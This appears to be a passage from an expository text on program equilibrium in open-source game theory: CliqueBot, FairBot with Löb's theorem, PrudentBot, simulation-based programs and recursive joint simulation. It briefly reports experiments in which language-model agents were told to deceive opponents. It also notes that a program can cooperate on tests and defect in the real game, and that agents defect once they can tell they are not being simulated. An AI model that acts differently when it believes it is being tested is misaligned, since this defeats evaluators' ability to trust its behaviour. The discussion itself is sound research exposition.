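The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Several authors discovered it independently from the 1980s onwards, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Two CliqueBots cooperate, so each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's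 CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium, although mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz generalises this to a folk theorem. Player i's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold player i when player i responds as well as possible:

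vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Here sᵢ is player i's strategy and s₋ᵢ lists the strategies of the others, who may each randomise. A set of payoffs is individually rational if every player i gets at least vᵢ, and feasible if some combination of strategies produces it. By the theorem, the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones.

To reach a given set of payoffs, all the players submit the same program. It contains the strategies that produce those payoffs and the strategies that hold each player to their threat point. It works as follows:

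1. Compare every other player's program with this one.
2. If player j's program is different, play this player's part in holding player j to vⱼ.
3. If all the programs match, play this player's part in producing the chosen payoffs.

A player who switches gets no more than their threat point, so they gain nothing by switching. For two players, the converse follows because either player can submit a program that ignores the other's code and plays the mixed strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, vᵢ, so no equilibrium can give that player less.

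In the Prisoner's Dilemma each threat point is 1, so the theorem allows unequal equilibria. Suppose the shared program makes the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate half the time. The first player gets 1.5 on average and the second gets 4. The first player has no reason to switch, because they would get at most 1 with any other program.

The theorem requires programs that always halt, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a language without loops. The programs must also be able to compare texts and randomise. The players randomise independently, so the theorem does not cover outcomes that need shared randomness, such as two friends tossing a coin to decide which of them chooses where they both eat. Later folk theorems for programs cover these outcomes too.

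The main weakness of these equilibria is that they depend on the programs' text, not on what the programs do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect, so each player gets 1 instead of 3. Caspar Oesterheld gives further examples in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan. One player might type an extra space, or write "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" where the other wrote "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect".

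Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text of a program. A program could also carry a list of acceptable partners, but its author would have to think of each one in advance. Barasz and colleagues expect a world of CliqueBots to resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does. It could simulate the other program, as Oesterheld (2018) proposes in *Robust program equilibrium*, or prove what the other program will do. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. In the idealised version, it can search through all proofs, however long.

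As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Vladimir Slepnev used Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

Let □φ mean "PA can prove φ", and let PA ⊢ φ express that PA does prove φ. Löb's theorem is then:

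If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

Whenever PA can prove the statement "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. PA can therefore prove that statement only when it can prove φ itself, which is surprising because the statement seems safe to assert about any φ.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof has five lines:

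| Line | What PA proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A → B) and (□B → A) | Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other does |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Combines the two halves of line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of both statements gives a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Follows from lines 3 and 2 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

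PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof of the other's cooperation and cooperates because of it.

The last line does most of the work, and one can see why it holds by following the proof of Löb's theorem for this case. Let C stand for "A and B". Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, outline the argument, which runs as follows:

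1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then C". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can then prove "if Ψ has a proof, then C". It can also prove that Ψ has a proof, by checking it. So PA can prove C.
3. Line 4 of the table states that if C has a proof, C is true. So if Ψ has a proof, C is true.
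4. Step 3 has just established what Ψ asserts, so Ψ has a proof.
5. By step 3 again, C is true. PA can carry out this whole argument, so it proves C.

No step requires one program to move first or to follow an endless chain of predictions about predictions.

Löb's theorem led the agent in the $5 and $10 problem to take the smaller bill, but here it makes both players better off. Critch and colleagues also study a variant of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of this variant defect against each other, even though it sounds more generous than FairBot. A proof of mutual defection would make both copies defect, just as a proof of mutual cooperation makes two FairBots cooperate.

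Two FairBots form a program equilibrium. FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so a player facing FairBot can never get 5, and no other program can earn more than 3. Their cooperation does not depend on matching text. Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots written in different programming languages will cooperate, as will many FairBots that use different systems of logic.

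The result also bears on the dispute over CDT. No program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it. A CDT programmer can accept this when choosing what to submit, because the other program has not yet read the code. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. Printing "defect" would have no causal effect on the other answer, so a causal calculation suggests that either program would gain by doing it. A program that made this calculation while running would defect, and FairBot would not cooperate with it.

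### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. FairBot gets 3 from this encounter and could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues treat the difference as a real loss, and propose a program called PrudentBot that avoids it. PrudentBot cooperates with a program X only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
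- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the second condition.

FairBot passes the second condition only because PrudentBot checks it in the stronger logic, PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects, but PA cannot, because an inconsistent PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. Once the second condition is met, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other through Löb's theorem, much as two FairBots do. The same reasoning applies to two PrudentBots, which would not cooperate if both conditions used PA.

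The table shows what each program earns against various opponents.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact copy of itself | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rewritten copy of itself | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against a third program. PA can prove that both FairBot and CooperateBot will cooperate with PrudentBot, so a program that considered only what PA can prove about the opponent's move against it would have to play the same move against both.

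Barasz and colleagues use an example to answer the objection, which many people feel, that it is wrong to exploit CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting their friends. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays the role of CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. If the person cared about the virus as much as about their friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

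There is also a strategic reason to defect. Among FairBots, a player does equally well by submitting CooperateBot, so nothing stops CooperateBots from becoming common. DefectBots can then earn 5 from each CooperateBot. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) makes this argument about a related game, where strategies that punish unconditional generosity keep other strategies from becoming unconditional.

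No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because somebody can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that PA can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 from TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. One can try to exclude such opponents, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with unfair problems, but Barasz and colleagues found no satisfactory definition of an optimal program even within their own restricted class.

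### Proofs of limited length

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch defines FairBotₖ, which considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. If k is too small for any relevant proof, two such programs defect. People usually guess that they also defect when k is huge, because each search should reach its limit before it can establish what the other program will do. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% gave this answer.

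It is wrong, because Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length. Let □ₙφ mean "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. If the proof system can prove

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold beyond which it can prove p(k) for every k. The function f(k) has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, because a proof about k must at least write k down, which takes about log k digits. The exact requirement also depends on how efficiently the system can check its own proofs.

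For FairBotₖ, let p(k) be the statement that two copies cooperate, and let f(k) = k. A proof of p(k) within k characters would make both copies cooperate, so the condition holds, and two copies cooperate for every sufficiently large k. Critch extends this to pairs of different programs, if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other cooperates. Each program's limit on proof length must also allow for the length of the other's code.

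A program that searches for the proof by trying every text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. But the theorem does not depend on the search order, and two programs that both tried the known proof of mutual cooperation first would finish almost immediately. The theorem does not settle how far this can work in practice for programs whose authors have not coordinated.

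Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, fully specify one proof system and check their results with the proof assistant Lean. They determine how FairBotₖ and its mirror image play against each other, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and each proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must choose opposite actions. Because no opponent can exploit FairBotₖ, it defects and its mirror image cooperates.

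PrudentBot is harder to adapt because it has to prove that its opponent's search will fail, and Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof may be longer than the search itself. Whether the proof fits within the same limit depends on an unsolved problem about how briefly a system can prove that it has no short contradictions. The unlimited version of PrudentBot could use a stronger logic, but the limited version can only raise its limit.

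Duclaux and colleagues also let eight programs compete, including FairBotₖ, CooperateBot, DefectBot and several that simulate their opponents. FairBotₖ is the only program that appears in every equilibrium with full cooperation, and both players submit it with a probability of at least 1/9. When the researchers simulated populations in which higher-earning programs spread, every population ended in full cooperation. This result assumes one answer to the unsolved problem, which affects two of the pairings. Under the other answer, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation.

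### Programs too opaque for proofs

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues note that it will therefore defect against an opponent made of "spaghetti code", even one that would have cooperated. They regard this partly as an advantage, because it gives programmers a reason to write code that others can check. A large neural network is much harder to check than tangled code, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Nobody has a practical way to prove from them that the network will cooperate in a given situation, so two such networks that followed FairBot's rule would both defect.

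Glass considers it hopeless in practice to verify a general program written by an adversary. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the three most successful ones ignored the code and played at random. Barasz and colleagues took their own results to show that robust cooperation is possible, but did not claim that it is practical.

Testing an opaque program cannot fully replace proving what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that see only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can always change what their program does without changing what the other program sees, the possible outcomes without randomisation are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect. For example, if a player sees only how a program behaves on a set of tests, the program can cooperate on all of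 them and defect in the real game. Tests can support cooperation only if the program cannot tell them apart from the real game.

An opaque system can get around this problem by writing a short, readable program and letting that program act for it. The other side then needs to understand only the program, provided that the program actually controls the action.

### Language models as players

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tried this arrangement with language models. To test whether models can read strategies, they first asked twelve models whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84.2% of the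 time after they scrambled every name in the code.

They then had agents based on Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write Python programs to play against each other:

- Each match lasted ten rounds, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as above. The programs could read each other's code as they played.
- After each match, both agents could see the program the other had used and write a new one. A run consisted of ten matches, and there were ten runs.
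- Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

The agents that avoided exploitation lost a little payoff to the other two types, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other, but by rewriting their programs between matches. Another model judged only 9.9% of their strategic responses from the second match on to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In a simulation where more successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a second game, which involved collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

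These results show that models that are no longer among the best could already read and counter each other's strategies. They are weaker evidence about program equilibrium, because over ten rounds a program can cooperate by copying its opponent's last move, without reading any source code.

Single encounters are a better test. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) observe in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the program could also be a prompt that a language model interprets, rather than code. Glass ran a tournament of this kind with nine strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and either splits a sum equally or takes all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the dictator's required. Each strategy played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

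| Strategy | Place | Strategies it shared with | Strategies that shared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share only with those who would share with you | 1st | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Always share | 8th | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Always take | 9th | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The winning strategy, called Mirror, resembles FairBot. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, and no finite chain of reasoning about what the other would do can decide between them. The language model chose sharing. A theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, whereas the outcome between two Mirrors depends on the model's judgement. That judgement tolerates changes of wording that would defeat CliqueBot, but the model can misread a strategy, and a player could try to exploit this by writing one that only sounds cooperative.

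## Programs that simulate each other and the repeated game inside the recursion

The most direct way for a program to predict another is to run it. This requires no proofs and works even on code that nobody understands. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program could run its opponent, with its own code as the opponent's input, and then copy the opponent's move. If Alice publishes such a program before Bob writes his, Bob does best to submit one that cooperates. But if both players submit it, Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, which runs Bob's, and neither ever makes a move.

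### Stopping the regress

Oesterheld stops the regress by having the program occasionally cooperate without looking at its opponent. The resulting program, ε-grounded FairBot, has two steps:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its opponent, and make the same move.

If both players submit this program, every run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The chance that the chain continues beyond n runs is therefore (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The innermost run cooperates, the run that started it copies this move, and so on outwards, so both programs cooperate. The chain contains 1/ε runs on average, including the original run, or 20 if ε is 5%. The programs also halt if only one of them includes the first step and the other always copies.

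A player might switch to a program that defects against grounded FairBot with probability q. Grounded FairBot responds to a simulated run of this program, which also defects with probability q but independently of the real run. It therefore cooperates with probability

c = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − q) = 1 − (1 − ε)q.

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player who switched expects

(1 − q) · 3c + q · (5c + 1 − c) = 3 − (1 − 3ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

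If ε is at most 1/3, this is never more than 3, so two grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium. If ε is larger, a program can get more than 3 by defecting with a small probability.

| ε | Payoff from always defecting | Payoff from defecting one time in six |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.40 | 2.86 |
| 33.3% | 2.33 | 2.98 |
| 40% | 2.60 | 3.02 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 3.07 |

Any ε up to 1/2 is safe against a program that always defects, but some of these values are unsafe against one that rarely defects. Defecting instead of cooperating gains a program 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. A program that rarely defects usually does so against a cooperator, while one that always defects usually meets defection in return.

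A smaller ε deters defection better but makes the chain of calls longer. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld agrees that this is somewhat wasteful and suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the result without making all the calls. Long chains can also cause defection. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent for up to one second and defects if the simulation hasn't finished. It would cooperate with grounded FairBot if the simulation finished, but it may run out of time.

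The same post describes a quick test meant to avoid nested simulations, which runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates. The test fails because the opponent can recognise it by reading the code of the program it is playing. Grounded FairBot avoids this problem because its simulated opponent faces the same program that the real opponent faces.

Like the FairBot that searches for proofs, grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld suggests this may be sensible because a player might choose at random between CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that meets CooperateBot may then be inside a simulation run by the second program, which will defect against it if it defects there. This matters only if the opponent's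 author was thinking strategically. In a tournament where many entrants have misunderstood the game, Oesterheld would try to exploit programs that always cooperate.

Players do not have to agree on whether to use proofs or simulations. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other:

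1. If there is a proof that grounded FairBot cooperates, the proof-based FairBot cooperates too, because that is its rule.
2. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, so does grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies.
3. A proof of grounded FairBot's cooperation would therefore make that cooperation true, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, but grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot therefore needs a small change. If it requires only that its opponent defect against DefectBot with at least some probability p ≤ 1 − ε, it also cooperates with grounded FairBot. CliqueBot still defects against all of them.

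### Each simulation as a round

Grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The innermost run plays the first round, cooperating without information about any earlier move. The run that started it receives this move and plays the second round, and so on until the real program plays the last round. A run has no information about how many others it is nested inside, just as players in a game that may end at any time cannot tell whether the current round is the last.

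Oesterheld turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way. With probability ε the program plays the strategy's opening move, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and plays the strategy's response. The programs have the same properties as the strategies, such as how much more an opponent can earn than they do. For example, tit for tat earns less than a constant defector only in the first round. Similarly, grounded FairBot earns 1 − ε against DefectBot, while DefectBot earns 1 + 4ε, so the difference is small when ε is small.

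The opening move can determine the outcome. If two programs each defect with probability ε and otherwise copy the other's simulated move, they always defect against each other, and each player gets 1. This is not an equilibrium, because either player could submit CooperateBot instead and get 3(1 − ε).

The method works only for strategies that depend solely on the opponent's last move. It cannot produce a program that repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, because the program has no record of its own last move.

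### Three or more players

With three players, a program could run both opponents with probability 1 − ε. Each run would then start 2 − 2ε others on average. If ε is 10%, this is 1.8, so there would be about 357 runs at the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues show that such programs may never halt. A run halts if it stops at once, or if both of the runs it starts halt, so the probability f of halting satisfies

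f = ε + (1 − ε)f².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and the smaller one is correct. If ε is 10%, the programs halt only about 11% of the time. Raising ε to one half or more would make them halt with probability 1, but they would then ignore the other players at least half the time.

A program could instead simulate one other player at random. This is enough to sustain cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. Suppose one player switches to a program that defects with probability q. Each of the others then defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because it may simulate the player that switched, either directly or through the third player. Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1, and each defection by another player lowers it by 1, so a player does not benefit from switching if ε is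 at most 1/3.

Simulating one player at random fails when the players need to know who defected first. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, the players are two traders and a judge. Each trader can cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8. The judge can fine one trader 3 and give the money to the other. A trader gains 5 by defecting, but loses 3 if it is fined and another 3 if the other trader retaliates, so only both penalties together deter it. If the judge simulates one trader and sees it defect, the judge cannot tell whether that trader defected first or was retaliating, and so does not know which trader to fine.

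Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first determine which round it is in, and then place the programs it simulates in earlier rounds. All programs read the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each one proceeds as follows:

1. Count the numbers that come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is the number of earlier rounds.
2. If T is zero, play the opening move of a chosen strategy for the repeated game.
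3. Otherwise, reconstruct the earlier rounds by running every program, including this one, on shortened lists. Removing the first T numbers gives the moves of round 1, removing the first T − 1 gives those of round 2, and so on.
4. Play the move that the strategy prescribes after this history.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so the real programs are in round 3. Each removes 0.62 and 0.35 and runs all the programs, which find 0.04 at the start of their list and play round 1. It then removes only 0.62 from the original list and runs the programs again. These find one number before 0.04, so they reconstruct round 1 in the same way and then play round 2. A simulated program cannot detect that numbers were removed from its list.

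Every simulation takes place in an earlier round than the run that started it, so the process always ends. The judge's program now has the complete history, so it can fine whichever trader defected first. Repeating the same simulations would still take infinitely long on average if ε is small. But each round requires only one distinct simulation per player, so programs that store the results finish in an average time that grows polynomially with 1/ε.

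Programs may also have private random numbers. If a simulated program uses them, the other programs can observe that it did so, but not its move. Their strategies can punish the use of private random numbers.

Cooper and colleagues prove that each player's expected payoff is exactly ε times the total it would earn in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, and so lasts 1/ε rounds on average. The result also holds if one player submits a different kind of program, as long as all the programs halt. It implies a folk theorem: for a small enough ε, programs of this kind can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its threat point. Because the programs share random numbers, this includes outcomes that depend on a shared coin toss.

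### Without shared random numbers

If the players have no common source of random numbers, each program can draw its own list and pass shortened versions of it to the programs it simulates. Such programs still halt against each other, and they can deter defection in the game with the judge and the traders. If a trader defects with probability q, the judge and the other trader each notice with probability at least q(1 − ε). The trader gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε), so defecting lowers its expected payoff if ε is below 1/6. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games in which, as here, a player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move.

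In some other games, a program does better by simulating its opponent more than once. Suppose Alice has $3, which she may keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob may keep it all or return $4. Alice's program sends the money only if a simulation of Bob's program returns the $4. If Bob's program always returns it, he gets $2. If he switches to a program that keeps everything with probability q, he expects (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars, which is $2.25 at q = 1/4, so he can gain by switching. If Alice's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to return the money, he expects (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is never more than $2.

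However, no amount of simulation is enough in every game. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates have 30 pieces of gold, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If two or more hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.
- Otherwise, a defector gets 14 and the pirates who did not defect get nothing. If all three defect, only pirates 1 and 2 get 14.
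- A pirate who is alone in hiring a lawyer pays 1 for it if nobody defects, and it has no other effect.

Any two pirates can hold the third to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so with shared random numbers the programs can sustain an equal split of 10 each. Without shared numbers, one of the two may hire a lawyer in a run where the other doesn't. Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using the number just after the first one below ε to decide. The other programs never remove this number when they shorten their lists, so each finds pirate 1 defecting either in every round it simulates or in none. Each detects the defection with probability 3/4, but both detect it in the same run with probability only 9/16. Pirate 1 expects 10.75 if they respond with lawyers and about 10.66 if they respond by defecting, so it gains by switching to this program in both cases.

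Cooper and colleagues extend this to programs that use the others' code only by running it and that still halt if another player's program changes its moves. The depth of a program's run is the number of levels of simulation below it, which varies with its random numbers. If a program defects only at depth t or more, another program can notice only at depth t + 1 or more. The proof that the pirates cannot sustain an equal split then goes as follows:

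1. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least 3/4 of the time. Pirate 1 switches to a program that defects at depth t or more.
2. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 at least 3/4 of the time, for an average of at least 10.5. They must therefore respond with lawyers.
3. Pirate 1 gains 4 by defecting when pirate 2 fails to notice. Even if pirate 3 always notices, pirate 1 loses only 1 when pirate 2 does too. To make switching unprofitable, pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time.
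4. Pirate 2 could likewise switch to a program that defects at depth t + 1 or more. To prevent this, pirate 1's program must reach depth t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time.
5. This contradicts the choice of t, so there is no such equilibrium.

Programs that compare texts can sustain the equal split because they always detect a switch to another program, even in runs where it would have cooperated. Programs that simulate each other respond only to behaviour, so they can miss a defection that happens only in certain runs.

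### Recursive joint simulation

Another way to coordinate the simulations is to have one device run them for both agents. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that takes two agents' source code, simulates their Prisoner's Dilemma and shows both agents the result before they choose. This does not help them cooperate if the simulated agents have no such device. An agent that has watched a simulation then knows that it is real and that its move can no longer influence the other agent's, so it defects.

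In the recursive version, the simulated agents first watch a simulation of their own, and so on. Each attempt to start a simulation succeeds with some probability p, such as 99%. When an attempt fails, the agents at that level move without having seen anything. Only the real agents' moves produce payoffs, and even simulated agents care only about those payoffs.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to playing the original game infinitely many times, with each round's payoff worth p times as much as the previous round's. The same strategies give the same expected payoffs in both. The proof has two parts:

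1. The innermost agents move first without seeing anything, the next pair sees their moves, and the real agents move last. This is a repeated game that continues after each round with probability p and pays only for the last round.
2. Round k is the last with probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p). If uₖ is the expected payoff in round k when the game gets that far, the expected payoff is Σₖ pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p) · uₖ. A repeated game that pays for every round, but discounts later ones, gives each round the same weight.

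Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and then always defect, a strategy known as grim trigger. An agent that has seen only cooperation is real with probability 1 − p, however many simulations it has watched. If it defects and is real, it gets 5. If it defects and is a simulation, the real agents see the defection and each get 1. Defecting therefore has an expected payoff of 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p, while cooperating gives 3, so cooperation is better whenever p exceeds 1/2. At p = 99%, the expected payoff from defecting is 1.04.

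A CDT agent can follow this reasoning, because a simulated agent's move causes what the real agents see. The agents also avoid the dispute over self-locating beliefs that the absent-minded driver problem raises, because each agent can see how many simulations lie inside its own and so never makes the same observation twice. Thirding and halving then give it the same probabilities. Given the other agent's strategy, an agent that chooses step by step can therefore carry out the policy that was best in advance.

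The theorem requires that agents cannot tell a simulation from reality. In one example from Kovarik and colleagues, Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does. Each authorises a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each also submits a program that takes a list of earlier donations and returns an amount, and Cecile runs the recursive simulation. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so they cannot tell whether they are being simulated. If they had to operate real bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

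Cooperation depends on the agents being uncertain which level is real. If the device always runs a fixed number of simulations, the real agents can tell that they are real by counting the simulations they have seen, so they defect. Cooperation then unravels level by level, as one-boxing did for the agent that knew which Newcomb problem was its last. A commenter on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* suggested preventing endless recursion by giving programs a fixed allowance of computing steps to divide among their simulations. This could cause the same problem, because a program that can read the size of its allowance may be able to tell that it is real.

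Because of the equivalence, the simulation game also has the bad equilibria of repeated games, such as both agents always defecting. Kovarik and colleagues point out that one agent can also use grim trigger to extort the other, for example by demanding to defect while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations they have watched is divisible by ten. When p is close to 1, the extorting agent gets about 3.2 and the other gets about 2.7, which is still better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

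### Logical time

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Abram Demski suggests that agents turn a single game into a repeated one whenever they reason about each other, without needing a device to do so. The idea depends on what he calls logical time, in which one calculation comes after another if it depends on the other's result. For example, when a chess player imagines making a move, sees that it would lose and chooses another, the choice comes after the imagined game in logical time.

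An agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma can similarly consider how the game would go if both players had less time to think. If it treats these simpler games as earlier rounds, it can play tit for tat in a game played only once. Demski thinks agents must learn about each other through these imagined games or something like them. If so, it would be odd for them to learn only how to play a single game, since they could also use the repetition to influence each other.

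Demski's most precise example is the FairBot that searches for proofs. One can calculate how such programs play by imagining a series of rounds, in which a statement counts as provable if it was true in every earlier round. No round comes before the first, so every statement counts as provable there and FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating unless its opponent defects, and then it defects in every later round, as grim trigger does. Each program's real move is the one it eventually keeps making. Two FairBots therefore cooperate with each other, and FairBot defects against DefectBot after cooperating in round 1.

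The same calculation explains why PrudentBot needs the stronger logic PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot in round 1, so it would fail a check that included that round. Even contradictions count as provable in round 1, and adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent excludes that round, so FairBot passes.

This method calculates the programs' moves exactly, but treating the rounds as experience that an agent learns from is only an analogy. Demski describes it as a way of conveying intuitions, "far from a proof of anything". The broader claim that all games are repeated in logical time has even less formal support. Kovarik and colleagues' theorem depends on agents being unable to tell whether they are real. An agent that only imagines simpler versions of a game may know that it is playing the real one, and it then has the same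 reason to defect as an agent that has watched a single simulation. Demski also notes that an agent's expectations usually summarise how similar situations have gone, whereas tit for tat responds to one particular earlier move.

Even if the analogy holds, repetition in logical time would make cooperation possible but not guarantee it. The agents would still need some way to settle on cooperation, because the folk theorem for repeated games also allows almost constant defection. Demski says bad equilibria have been hard to avoid in any decision algorithm researchers know how to write down.

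## Agents that learn to predict each other

Most agents cannot read or run other agents' code, so they have to learn from behaviour. A Bayesian player starts with a prior over the policies the other player might be following, updates it on every move, and plays the best reply to its current beliefs. If both players do this, each one's policy depends on its prior about the other. Each prior therefore has to include the possibility that the other player is reasoning about that prior.

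### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players can learn to predict each other in games that repeat forever, where all players see every move and know their own payoffs. The proof assumes that each player's prior gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow, a condition called a grain of truth. The players' forecasts then become accurate, and play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

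Even a tiny grain is enough. Let ν be a hypothesis about how the others behave, w(ν) its prior weight, and ν(h) the probability it gives to a course of play h. The player's overall forecast is ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h), summed over all its hypotheses. If the true hypothesis μ is among them, then

ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ(h) for every h,

and the information the player loses by using its forecasts in place of the true probabilities is at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits on average, over the whole infinite game. If the truth has a prior weight of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the others' behaviour need not be stable, because a hypothesis can describe a player that is itself learning.

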